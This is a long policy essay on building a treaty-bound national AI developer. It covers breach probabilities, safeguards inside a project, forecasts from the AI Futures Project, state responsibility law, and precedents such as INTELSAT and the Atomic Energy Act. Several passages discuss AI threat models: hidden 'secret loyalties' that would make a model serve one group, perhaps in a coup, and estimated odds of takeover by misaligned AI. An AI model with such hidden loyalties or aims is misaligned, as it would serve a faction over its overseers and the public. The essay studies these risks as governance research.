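It is also doubtful that the companies would breach independently, because they watch each other closely and the same event, such as a rumour about a Chinese breakthrough, might tempt them all at once. The chance of at least one breach would be 5 per cent if they always breached together, the same as for a single company, and 25 per cent if they never breached at the same time.

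The most important common cause is the government itself. A state that decides to cheat can order a company to train a forbidden model, or it can build a secret site of its own, and the country is then in breach even if the other companies comply. Suppose the chance of such a decision is 10 per cent under either system. Compliance is still more likely with a single developer. If that developer's own chance of breach is 5 per cent, the chance of compliance is 0.90 × 0.95, about 86 per cent, compared with 0.90 × 0.774, about 70 per cent, for five companies.

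But the chance of deliberate cheating may depend on whether private companies or a state Laboratory develop the AI. To cheat through private companies, a government has to involve managers, investors and staff who do not work for it, and any of them might talk. A government with its own Laboratory already has the scientists, the chips and the secrecy. If having the Laboratory raised the chance of deliberate cheating above about 27 per cent, the advantage would disappear.

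| Assumption | Five companies: chance of compliance | One developer: chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Each body has a 5% chance of breach, and the government never cheats | 77% | 95% |
| The government also has a 10% chance of cheating in both systems | 70% | 86% |
| The government has a 10% chance of cheating with companies and 30% with its own developer | 70% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the calculations show that the disagreement is over whether reckless companies or governments are the greater danger. People have good reason to want a single developer only if they mainly fear the companies.

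### The case against a central project

The best-known argument against centralizing is mostly about governments. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, compares having one project in the United States and its allies with having several. It does not assume a treaty, so some parts of its argument apply better than others to a treaty-bound developer.

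They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams within a project can race each other and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Competition also has some good effects, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

Centralizing could ease or intensify the race with China. A country that is far ahead has time to stop and do safety work, and putting all of America's chips into one project might lengthen its lead. But China might centralize in response, and might do it faster. It might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off chip supplies. If politicians had presented the project to voters as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when AI was about to overtake people, which is when Hadshar and Davidson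 think a pause would be most valuable.

A treaty in force would answer part of this objection, because China would reach the same ceiling if it sped up, and a pause would bind both sides. Before the treaty takes effect, however, the objection applies in full. Congress might create the Laboratory years before the Senate voted on the treaty, and to Beijing the first stage of a treaty-bound developer would look like the first stage of a race. Beijing would have some reason to think so, since a 2024 report from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A government that wanted the arrangement to calm its rivals would have to negotiate the treaty before creating the Laboratory, or at least at the same time.

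The objection that a single developer would concentrate power is harder to answer. When several companies are at the frontier, each has experts who could notice and expose wrongdoing at another. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, hidden dispositions that would make an AI system serve one person or group, perhaps in a coup. A lone project would also be closely tied to the government and would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone outside it would become weaker by comparison.

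A treaty does little about any of that, and could make it worse by giving the monopoly the backing of international law. Chinese inspectors in the Laboratory would be looking for oversized training runs. If a president used a lawful model against domestic opponents, the inspectors would have no duty to notice and might not want to prevent it.

The danger might be smaller if the project could only train basic models and test their safety, and had to share slightly less advanced ones with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson like the idea but doubt that it would last. The state could change the rule that made the project share its models, whereas a company in a competitive market has to share its products to survive. They had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

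They expect a single project to be harder to steal models from, but also a more tempting target. It might stop criminals and weaker states from stealing models but do little to stop China.

They conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but guess that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They add that how well either system is run matters much more than which one is chosen. They would change their minds if regulators could not restrain companies, if China could not keep up, or if somebody designed convincing safeguards. Their answer also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims at under 10 per cent, and someone with a much higher figure might accept more concentrated power to reduce it.

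Two years later, neither the United States nor China has merged its developers, so the prediction that China would copy an American project is untested. The claim that centralization is not inevitable has held up so far. The hope that Washington would regulate several companies well has less support. The restriction on Fable 5 showed that the government could step in, but its 2026 order on frontier models leaves pre-release access voluntary.

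### Safeguards inside the project

The most detailed set of safeguards is the one that Hastings-Woodhouse drew up in 2025 after interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance. Several of its seven features try to ensure that bad news reaches people who can stop the work. Technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever it showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever the project had scaled up its "effective compute" by a set factor. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.)

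OpenAI's safety framework at the time required tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would produce six, three and two reports respectively. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends cautious thresholds, with a wide gap between an ability that staff must report and one that halts the project.

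The model for emergencies is CRITIC, the American system for rushing urgent intelligence to the president, which cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Researchers with doubts could also use a dissent channel, in which a representative would argue their case without naming them, and somebody would have to resolve the dispute, not just file it.

Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to produce evidence that the next stage was safe before continuing. A risk team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The oversight board would get its authority from Congress, which should make it harder for a president to overrule than an internal committee would be.

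The most important feature for a treaty is what Hastings-Woodhouse calls optionality, which means that the project's leaders should keep the option of giving up the race if evidence shows that they cannot build AGI safely. A geopolitics division would follow rival projects, prepare for difficult negotiations, and plan for stolen models, military threats and attempts to seize power from inside. Leaders would also need a plan for using an American lead without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. If they could not find one, they should put diplomacy first.

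These are sensible rules, and most would be useful in a private company too. They would do most to prevent accidents and reckless decisions, lowering the Laboratory's 5 per cent in the example above. They would do less to prevent a deliberate decision at the top, because the board, the auditors and the dissent channel all belong to the government whose conduct is in question. A foreign government would have little reason to rely on them unless it could see their reports.

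### Plans with and without an agreement

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have compared agreement with national concentration more directly. In a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh sorts possible American strategies into four plans:

- Plan A is a verified agreement, chiefly with China, to slow down.
- Plan B has no strong agreement. The US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that will not cooperate, and spends the lead on safety research.
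- Plan C leaves the lead to one or more fairly cautious companies.
- Plan D is an open race between companies.

Marsh thinks Plan A carries at most half Plan B's risk of catastrophe, partly because a government in a race can always claim that strategy requires secrecy. In July 2026 the group published a full scenario for Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029.

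| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 50% | 25% |
| C+: regulation of American companies | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The figures are informed guesses about events that have never happened, so the pattern is more useful than the numbers. By these estimates, an agreement raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 22 percentage points compared with Plan B. Plan B raises that chance by only five points compared with regulating private companies, and it does not raise the chance of a great future.

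The scenario's closest equivalent to a national developer appears in Plan B. According to Hamamoto, the United States merges the staff, chips and algorithms of its main laboratories into one project under the president's ultimate control. Other countries ask how they could check what the project is doing, and get no good answer because the United States will not admit foreign inspectors. The merger can't fairly be blamed for all of Plan B's poor score, since the plan also includes sabotage and a real danger of war.

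None of the plans includes both an international agreement and national developers. Under Plan A, many companies develop AI and publish their research, partly so that outsiders can spot hidden loyalties, and the ranking gives no reason to expect that concentrating development would improve an agreement. Five of the authors put the chance of Plan A, which they prefer, at between 3 and 15 per cent, and the chance of Plan D at between 25 and 50 per cent.

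### Restraining a body that the state profits from

A treaty-bound government would have to hold back a laboratory that strengthened its army and economy. The record on this kind of self-restraint is mixed. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union slowed its bomb programme during the talks of 1946, and the Soviet Union later ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had joined. But New START did limit missile launchers that the American and Russian armed forces themselves operated. Those launchers were easy to count, and both countries kept enough of them to feel safe. A training run is much harder to detect, and a government curious about what AI could do beyond the treaty's limit may not feel safe staying within it.

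A rough sum shows how strong the temptation could be. The authors of Plan A estimate that a covert project in their scenario would have less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and also progressing fast enough to win, according to a passage quoted on the AI Futures Project blog. They conclude that it would not be worth trying. Suppose the chance is exactly 10 per cent, a successful project is worth G to the government, and a failed one costs it L. Cheating pays if

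0.1 × G > 0.9 × L,

that is, if G is more than nine times L. For most weapons that would be a high bar. For superintelligence it might not be, if leaders believed that it would bring them lasting dominance and that they could control it. A reader of the blog raised a further problem: China might gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the treaty would meanwhile have slowed the United States. That adds a benefit on the left-hand side which does not depend on success.

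Secrecy makes national developers more vulnerable than Plan A to cheating on hidden chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter proposed restricting AI research to people with security clearances, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient new method, and either could secretly run it on hidden chips. The deal would survive only if each government feared the technology enough not to use it even when nobody could tell.

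Parallel national developers with mutual inspection would be in much the same position. Publishing the research, as Plan A does, removes the governments' private advantage, but it also gives the method to every company and small group with enough chips. States that chose national developers partly to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading would be reluctant to publish it.

A government's promise is easier to believe when keeping it means giving up less. A ceiling that left the Laboratory years of useful work would help at first, but less as the Laboratory approached it. Hadshar and Davidson's narrower project might also help, because private companies would adapt and sell the models and the state would not control every use of them. Those companies would have a commercial reason to complain if the models they received stopped improving, but they could not complain about a better model that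 the Laboratory had trained in secret.

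## How a treaty can bind a national developer

If the United States joined a treaty that capped the Laboratory's training runs, it would be making a promise that the Laboratory had to keep. The Laboratory would not ordinarily be a party to the treaty, so China would want to know what happens if the Laboratory breaks the rules and the US government denies any involvement.

### Why the state is the party

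The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the main rules for treaties, defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to be bound by it and the treaty is in force for that state. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. A companion convention, *1986 VCLTIO*, covers treaties that international organizations make with states or with one another. Neither convention covers agreements made with companies or national laboratories.

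OpenAI could sign a written promise to the Chinese government, but it would not bind the United States or Anthropic. A signature by the Laboratory's director would not bind the United States either, because under the Vienna Convention an act by someone without authority to represent the state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

There are also practical reasons for making the state the party. Only the US government can let Chinese inspectors into the country, or prosecute managers who hide a training run from them. It also can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If an American judge ruled that inspectors needed a warrant to enter the Laboratory and then refused to grant one, the Laboratory would have to obey, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

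### When the Laboratory's acts count as the state's

If the Laboratory trained a model above the treaty ceiling, lawyers would ask whether the run counted as the conduct of the United States. The usual answer comes from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

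Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official role is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts and the armed forces. If the Laboratory were a federal agency like NASA, a run above the ceiling would be an act of the United States. This would be true even if the director had disobeyed the president, because under Article 7 a state is also responsible for what officials do when they exceed their authority.

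Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have some public power by law, such as a railway company with its own police. The state is responsible when the railway's police arrest someone, but not when the railway sells a ticket. If Congress allowed a privately owned Laboratory to license smaller AI developers, its licensing decisions would count as American acts, but its training runs might not, since private companies train models too.

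Article 8 applies to people or companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The control must extend to the conduct in question. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the contras did, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of their operations. The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" for armed groups, although it was deciding a different legal question. On the stricter test, China would have to show that the US government had directed or controlled the particular training run, and most of the evidence would be in Washington.

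International law treats a company as separate from its owner, and the conduct of state-owned companies counts as the state's only in exceptional cases. *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (Bekker, 2023) quotes a United Nations definition under which a company can be state-owned even if the government has only a significant minority stake. When Iran's state oil company seized some property, a tribunal did not hold Iran responsible, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to bring about the seizure. The same tribunal did hold Iran responsible in cases where the government had used its control of a company to get a particular result.

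| Legal form of the Laboratory | When a run above the ceiling is an American act |
|---|---|
| Federal agency | Whenever the Laboratory acts in its official role, even against orders |
| Company with some public powers | If the run is a use of those powers, which is open to argument, or if the government directed it |
| State-owned company without public powers | If the government instructed, directed or controlled the run |
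| Private company without public powers | If the government instructed, directed or controlled the run |

These rules give an advantage to a government that keeps its developer at arm's length. A treaty can remove that advantage by having each state promise a result, for example that nobody on its territory will train a model above the ceiling. A training run above the ceiling would then put the state in breach, whoever ordered it. States can also agree that everything a national developer does will count as its state's own conduct, because special rules that states adopt between themselves override the general ones.

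### INTELSAT and its two agreements

The closest precedent for the whole arrangement is INTELSAT, the organization that built the first global communications satellite system. Each member state chose one body to take part on its behalf. MacAskill uses INTELSAT as the model for his proposed AGI project.

The American body in Intelsat existed before Intelsat did. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a 1961 argument within the US government over who should own a global satellite system. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments, while the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to be too slow. In 1962 Congress settled on a private company with some state influence, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telephone companies and similar carriers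 held half of its shares, and public investors held the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

Eleven countries set up INTELSAT under interim agreements in 1964. Its permanent terms are in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). Each state that joined this main agreement also had to sign a second one, the Operating Agreement, or designate "a telecommunications entity, public or private" to sign it. The United States designated COMSAT, and in many other countries the signatory was the only telephone company. The main agreement covered matters between governments, such as amendments, and the Operating Agreement covered the members' investments and payments.

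The main INTELSAT agreement left relations between a state and its designated entity to that state's law, so it did not specify how the United States should control COMSAT. Wear (1995), INTELSAT's general counsel, described the organization in *INTELSAT* as having elements of both a commercial company and an intergovernmental body.

COMSAT also managed the satellite system for all members. It answered to INTELSAT's Board of Governors, where it had the largest vote. The permanent agreement kept it as manager for up to six more years and barred INTELSAT's Secretary General from supervising it. Other members could tolerate this while COMSAT had the best technology and only telephone calls were at stake. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be to let the American Laboratory run the inspections.

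### Votes, entry into force and the Soviet Union

Votes on the Board depended on how much each member used the system. At first INTELSAT estimated use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. The US share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent, so the United States could block any decision but could not make the important ones alone.

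The permanent agreement capped any one governor at 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. A governor with 40 per cent could always block the first route, because the others held only 60 per cent, but needed three allies to block the second. On a board of 24, for example, any 21 governors could pass a decision.

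Allocating votes by use suits a service that members pay for. But if an AI treaty gave votes in proportion to computing power, a state could gain influence by building more of what the treaty was meant to restrain.

The INTELSAT agreement could enter into force only after two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the investment quotas, had accepted it. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so the agreement could not take effect without US acceptance. It would have lapsed if it had not taken effect within eighteen months of opening for signature. It entered into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline.

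No state was bound until it or its designated entity had signed the Operating Agreement. The same rule would be useful for AI. If the United States ratified but the Laboratory had not yet accepted its duties in writing, China would not have to treat the United States as a full party.

The Soviet Union did not join INTELSAT. According to Forethought, the United States negotiated with a small group of allies, partly because it feared that Moscow would delay talks at the United Nations. The Soviet Union had little reason to want an international system, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, and allocating votes by international use would presumably have given it few. In 1971 it launched a rival system, Intersputnik, which remained small. The People's Republic of China joined INTELSAT in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect.

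The Soviet Union's absence did INTELSAT little harm, because calls between New York and London worked just as well without Soviet participation. A limit on AI would be much less useful if the main rival did not join.

### Supervision after privatization

INTELSAT's system of one entity per country weakened as telephone monopolies ended. Wear explains that the signatory had been the only gateway to INTELSAT's satellites in its territory. New telephone companies therefore had to ask for capacity from a signatory that was often their direct competitor. By 1995 INTELSAT was letting some of these companies deal with it directly. American AI companies could face the same problem if they depended on the Laboratory for their base models while it sold competing services.

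In 2001 the members privatized INTELSAT. Rival satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries. The satellites went to a private company, Intelsat. The treaty organization survived as ITSO, which has 149 member states and monitors how the company carries out the public duties it took on. ITSO (2026) describes these duties as maintaining global coverage, serving customers who depend on the system for a basic connection, and giving access without discrimination.

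ITSO's power over Intelsat comes mainly from a contract called the Public Services Agreement. Conny Kullman signed it for both sides, as the outgoing head of the treaty organization and as the company's chief executive. According to ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025), Intelsat pays for its own supervision and negotiates the amount with ITSO. ITSO complains that Intelsat paid less than the contract required and less than the budget ITSO's member states had approved. ITSO began arbitration in late 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy stopped the case before a final ruling. Some member states had to support ITSO in the meantime, and ITSO still owed them money in 2025. The two sides also repeatedly disputed how much information Intelsat had to provide.

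ITSO was a party to these disputes, and Intelsat might give a different account of the sums. But the design is clearly weak, because an AI inspectorate that had to negotiate its budget with the Laboratory would find it hard to offend the Laboratory. ITSO also cannot amend the contract without the company's consent. It says that it wants to become less of a supervisor and more of a partner, which is reasonable for a satellite organization but would be alarming in an inspectorate. The company on the other side of the contract has been SES since July 2025, according to ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026).

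The treaty does offer ITSO one stronger means of pressure, because the company could lose something it needs. Since 2017, if the company misuses or gives up radio frequencies it inherited from INTELSAT, they can go to other companies that accept the same public duties. The nearest equivalent in AI would be chips. The United States could lend them to the Laboratory on condition that it kept the treaty's rules, and move them to another operator if it did not.

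### Private companies in space and on the seabed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 mostly avoids the question of whether a violation is the state's act or the company's. It makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires the state to authorize and continuously supervise what its companies do there. The United States is therefore responsible to other countries when SpaceX launches a rocket under an American licence.

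A 1972 convention also makes a state that launches an object into space liable for the harm it causes on the ground, and the victim does not have to prove fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars.

Rules on deep-sea mining require less of the state. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may explore or mine the international seabed only if a state that belongs to the convention sponsors it. The company also signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, so it has duties of its own, much as COMSAT did under the Operating Agreement. But the sponsoring state only has to take reasonable steps to make the company comply. In 2011 a chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal advised that a state that had taken those steps would not be liable for the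 company's violations, even if some damage went uncompensated.

Requiring only reasonable steps would be too weak a standard for the Laboratory, which the US government would either own or closely control. That standard might be fair in the case of someone with no ties to the government who secretly trained a model.

### A model structure for AI

The six clauses below combine these precedents. They are illustrative and do not come from any draft treaty. They assume an international inspectorate and the two compute limits from the running example, the lower line and the ceiling.

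> **Designation.** Each party names one public or private body as its national developer. The body signs an operating agreement with the inspectorate. The treaty does not enter into force for a party until its national developer has signed this agreement.

This is INTELSAT's arrangement of two agreements, including its rule that a state is not bound until the second is signed. Because each state could choose a public or a private body, the United States could appoint a licensed company and China a state institute. The operating agreement would give the inspectorate a direct claim against the developer, but the state would keep its own duties, since a contract alone worked badly for ITSO.

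> **Exclusivity.** Only the national developer may train a model above the lower line on a party's territory or under the party's control elsewhere, and not even the national developer may train one above the ceiling. These limits also apply to military and intelligence work.

Little of this clause comes from INTELSAT, whose members could set up separate satellite systems after consulting the organization and were not bound by its recommendations. The sole-operator rule comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and the idea of a ceiling comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues. The words "or under its control elsewhere" are meant to stop the United States from moving a forbidden project to a data centre abroad.

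> **Supervision.** Each party must license its national developer, supervise it continuously, and prevent anyone else from doing restricted work. A party may not use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

The clause takes the duty to authorize and supervise from the Outer Space Treaty and the rule about domestic law from the Vienna Convention. That rule would apply even if the clause omitted it, but it is worth including because legislators will read it there.

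> **Access.** Inspectors may enter the national developer's sites, examine its records of computing use and question its staff. The parties pay for the inspectorate in fixed shares, and no developer may withhold the money or negotiate the amount.

The draft by Scher and colleagues already gives inspectors access to training sites. The funding rule is a response to ITSO's troubles. A government could still refuse to pay its share, but the other parties would see that as a dispute with a state and could treat it as a warning. They would not have to work out whether a company was short of cash.

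> **Liability.** Every act of a national developer counts as an act of the party that named it, even if the party did not order or know of the act. If anyone else breaks the limits, the party is in breach unless it took reasonable steps to prevent the violation, stopped it promptly and reported it.

The rule for the Laboratory is close to Article 4, and the Outer Space Treaty is a precedent for extending such a rule to private companies. Nobody would need to prove who gave an order. The softer rule for everybody else adapts the standard for seabed sponsors and adds a reason for governments to report violations themselves. If the FBI found an illegal training run in Texas, the United States would do better to tell the inspectors at once than to hope they never found out. This incentive would slightly weaken the exclusivity clause, because a government might secretly back a project and report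 it only when discovery was near. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate such reports.

> **Replacement.** A party may replace its national developer, and must do so if the inspectorate suspends that developer for a serious violation. The new developer takes over the old one's duties. The old one must surrender its restricted models and computing power. A sale, merger or bankruptcy does not end any of these duties.

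Most of this follows the INTELSAT agreement. If a signatory failed to meet its obligations, the Board could suspend it after three months, and the members could then remove it. Its government then had to take over the role, name a replacement or leave the organization. A government could also replace its signatory voluntarily once the new one had accepted the outstanding obligations. The duty to hand over models is new, because a removed laboratory could otherwise keep using copies of its software. The last sentence was added because of Intelsat's bankruptcy.

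Suppose an engineer's mistake causes a run at a privately owned American Laboratory to slightly exceed the ceiling. Under the general rules, to hold the United States responsible, China would have to show that the government had directed the run or that the Laboratory was using public powers. Under the liability clause, the United States is responsible from the start, and the two governments can argue about how serious the breach was. The Laboratory would be suspended only if the inspectorate found the violation grave enough.

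### Military technology

None of these precedents restrained a rival's most valued military technology. The INTELSAT agreement exempted separate satellite facilities that a state used solely for national security, and armed forces built their own systems. Forethought notes that American export rules made it hard for INTELSAT to obtain technical information from military projects. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but both superpowers kept the ballistic missiles that mattered most to them. The seabed rules govern minerals, and the United States has never joined the convention.

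INTELSAT's members also got satellite service and, according to Wear, usually a return of at least 14 per cent on their capital, so suspension was a real punishment. The treaty, by contrast, would mainly restrict the Laboratory. If the United States left, inspections would end and the Laboratory could train larger models. To punish the Laboratory, the other parties would have to withhold something else that the treaty provided, such as chips.

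Forethought accepts that AGI would have much greater military importance than communications satellites. It suggests that a joint project could deal with this by limiting its membership, perhaps to the United States and the four English-speaking allies with which it shares intelligence. A smaller membership may make it easier to share secrets, but it does not restrain China.

Arms control treaties have limited weapons that states valued, as New START did with missile launchers. The armed forces that held those launchers were clearly organs of the state and had no civilian customers. The Laboratory's models, by contrast, would serve both civilian and military users, so if the treaty copied INTELSAT's exemption for national security, a government could claim it for almost any large training run. Without the exemption, the American and Chinese armed forces would each have to let the other side's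 inspectors into the laboratory that supplied their best AI.

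## Creating the developer under national law

If a treaty requires each party to name its national developer, each party must first have one. The United States has several competing companies and no law that would reduce them to one. It could buy a company, take one and pay compensation, use the president's emergency powers over industry, or pass a law that gives one body an exclusive licence to train frontier models. Buying or taking a company changes who owns it but leaves its competitors free to train these models. Of these measures, only the exclusive licence is designed to stop competitors from training them.

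### Four routes in American law

Buying a company is legally the simplest route if its owners want to sell. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to do government work unless Congress has specifically allowed it, so Congress would have to authorize the purchase as well as fund it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values half of the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year, though one company would cost less. But OpenAI and Google would still be training frontier models if the United States bought only Anthropic.

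The government has been buying smaller stakes in other industries. In 2025 it invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 10 per cent share, according to Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?*. American Action Forum's *AI* lists the legal powers used for such deals: the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and the conversion of federal loans into shares. Huddleston and DeHaven's *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026) objects that the deals lack clear government-wide authority from Congress. Such stakes give the state some influence over a company but do not stop others from building the same thing.

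If the owners refused to sell, Congress could authorise the government to take the company. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution permits this if the property is taken for public use and the government pays just compensation, which normally means the market price. A president can't do this without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so on his own.

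A takeover would cost about as much as a purchase, and the owners would probably go to court over the price. The Cairo Review predicts further disputes about liability and intellectual property, because the leading laboratories have contracts for cloud services, chips and energy with many other companies. The government could take the shares, the chips and the models, but the researchers could resign. As with a purchase, the state-owned company would still have private competitors unless Congress took over all of them.

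The Defense Production Act of 1950 is an appealing option because it is already law, but it no longer lets a president take over companies. The original act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The act still lets the president allocate scarce materials and services and make companies fill defence orders ahead of other customers. It also lets the government demand information, and the 2023 executive order used that power to make AI companies report on their largest models.

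A president could still use the act to direct chips to the Laboratory, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario. The main obstacle is that before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt that market. A court might accept such a finding in a war but would probably question it as the basis for a permanent monopoly. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. This route might produce a single frontier developer for a while, because nobody else could get enough chips, but other companies could start again once supplies recovered.

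Congress could create an exclusive licence under its power to regulate commerce between the states. It would forbid anyone to train a model above the lower line without a licence, and then provide for only one. The holder could be a federal agency or a private company with public duties, as COMSAT was.

The main obstacle would be the companies that lost out. They would lobby against the bill and then sue, arguing that the ban had destroyed so much of their value that the government owed them compensation. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal, courts consider how much the owner lost, what investors could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. In the running example, the companies could keep selling their existing models and building smaller ones, which would help the government's case. The companies might also claim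 that the ban violated their right to free speech. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that people who design AI algorithms have free expression rights in the design. A limit on computing power should be easier to defend against that claim than a rule about what models may output.

### The atomic monopoly of 1946

Congress has created a monopoly like this before. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch presented the American plan for international control. The act set up a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the "exclusive owner" of all facilities for producing fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb.

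The one exception allowed private owners to keep research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. This lower threshold is much like the one in the running example, except that Congress based it on the capacity to make bomb material and left the Commission to judge which facilities fell below it.

All fissionable material in the country, including any produced later, became the Commission's property, and the owners received just compensation. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer it without a licence. The act also ended patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, again with compensation.

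The act banned any "person" from making atomic weapons without authorisation. Its definition of "person" covered every part of the government except the Commission, so the ban applied to other federal agencies, including the Army. A law creating the Laboratory would need a similar definition, because American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Without one, the Laboratory's monopoly might not stop the National Security Agency from training its own frontier model.

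The government owned the Commission's plants, but the Commission could hire contractors to run them. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Similarly, the United States could own the Laboratory's data centres and models and pay OpenAI to operate them.

The most useful part of the act for a treaty is its section on "international arrangements". The term covered any treaty approved by the Senate and any international agreement approved by Congress, while it was in force. If a later arrangement conflicted with part of the act, that part would be "of no further force or effect". The Commission also had to give "maximum effect" to the arrangement's policies. If the Baruch Plan had taken effect, the international authority would have overridden the American monopoly wherever the two conflicted,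 without Congress having to repeal anything.

With a similar clause in a law creating the Laboratory, the United States would show China that it expected to accept limits. The clause would not commit the United States to any. It could remove American rules that conflicted with a treaty, but it couldn't create new ones, such as a penalty for hiding a training run from inspectors. The 1946 act also showed how a monopoly could damage cooperation. It barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, lost most of its access to American work.

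Creating the atomic monopoly was easy because the government already had one. The Army had built the main plants during the war, and the president only had to transfer them to the Commission. In AI, private investors own almost everything the Laboratory would need. The atomic monopoly also did not last. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence from 1954, and their fuel from 1964, because it wanted a nuclear power industry. A law that took frontier AI away from companies already selling it would face much stronger commercial pressure from the start.

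### Half of every company

The 2026 argument over public ownership has mostly been about who should profit from AI and have a say in it. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to make the public partners in the AI revolution, but he gave few details. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned the same day that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government.

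Senator Sanders published a much more specific bill on 18 June. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in shares, on the largest AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A company such as Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Altman told Sanders that he supported the principle but not the 50 per cent, according to Hajdari.

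Huddleston and DeHaven think the bill would probably violate the Fifth Amendment by taking property without paying for it. They quote their Cato Institute colleague Ilya Somin, who calls the transfer "a pretty obvious case of confiscation" whatever name Congress gives it. Supporters could answer that Congress has wide power to tax, but a tax that a company can pay only by handing over half of itself looks very different from an ordinary one. If a court required compensation, the government would have to pay the market price.

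Even if the bill survived in court, it would not create a national developer. If it applied to five frontier companies, the public would own half of each, but each would still have its own board, research team and models, and inspectors would have to visit all five. A new company with rich investors and few customers could also train a frontier model without owing the tax, because its sales would be below $200 million.

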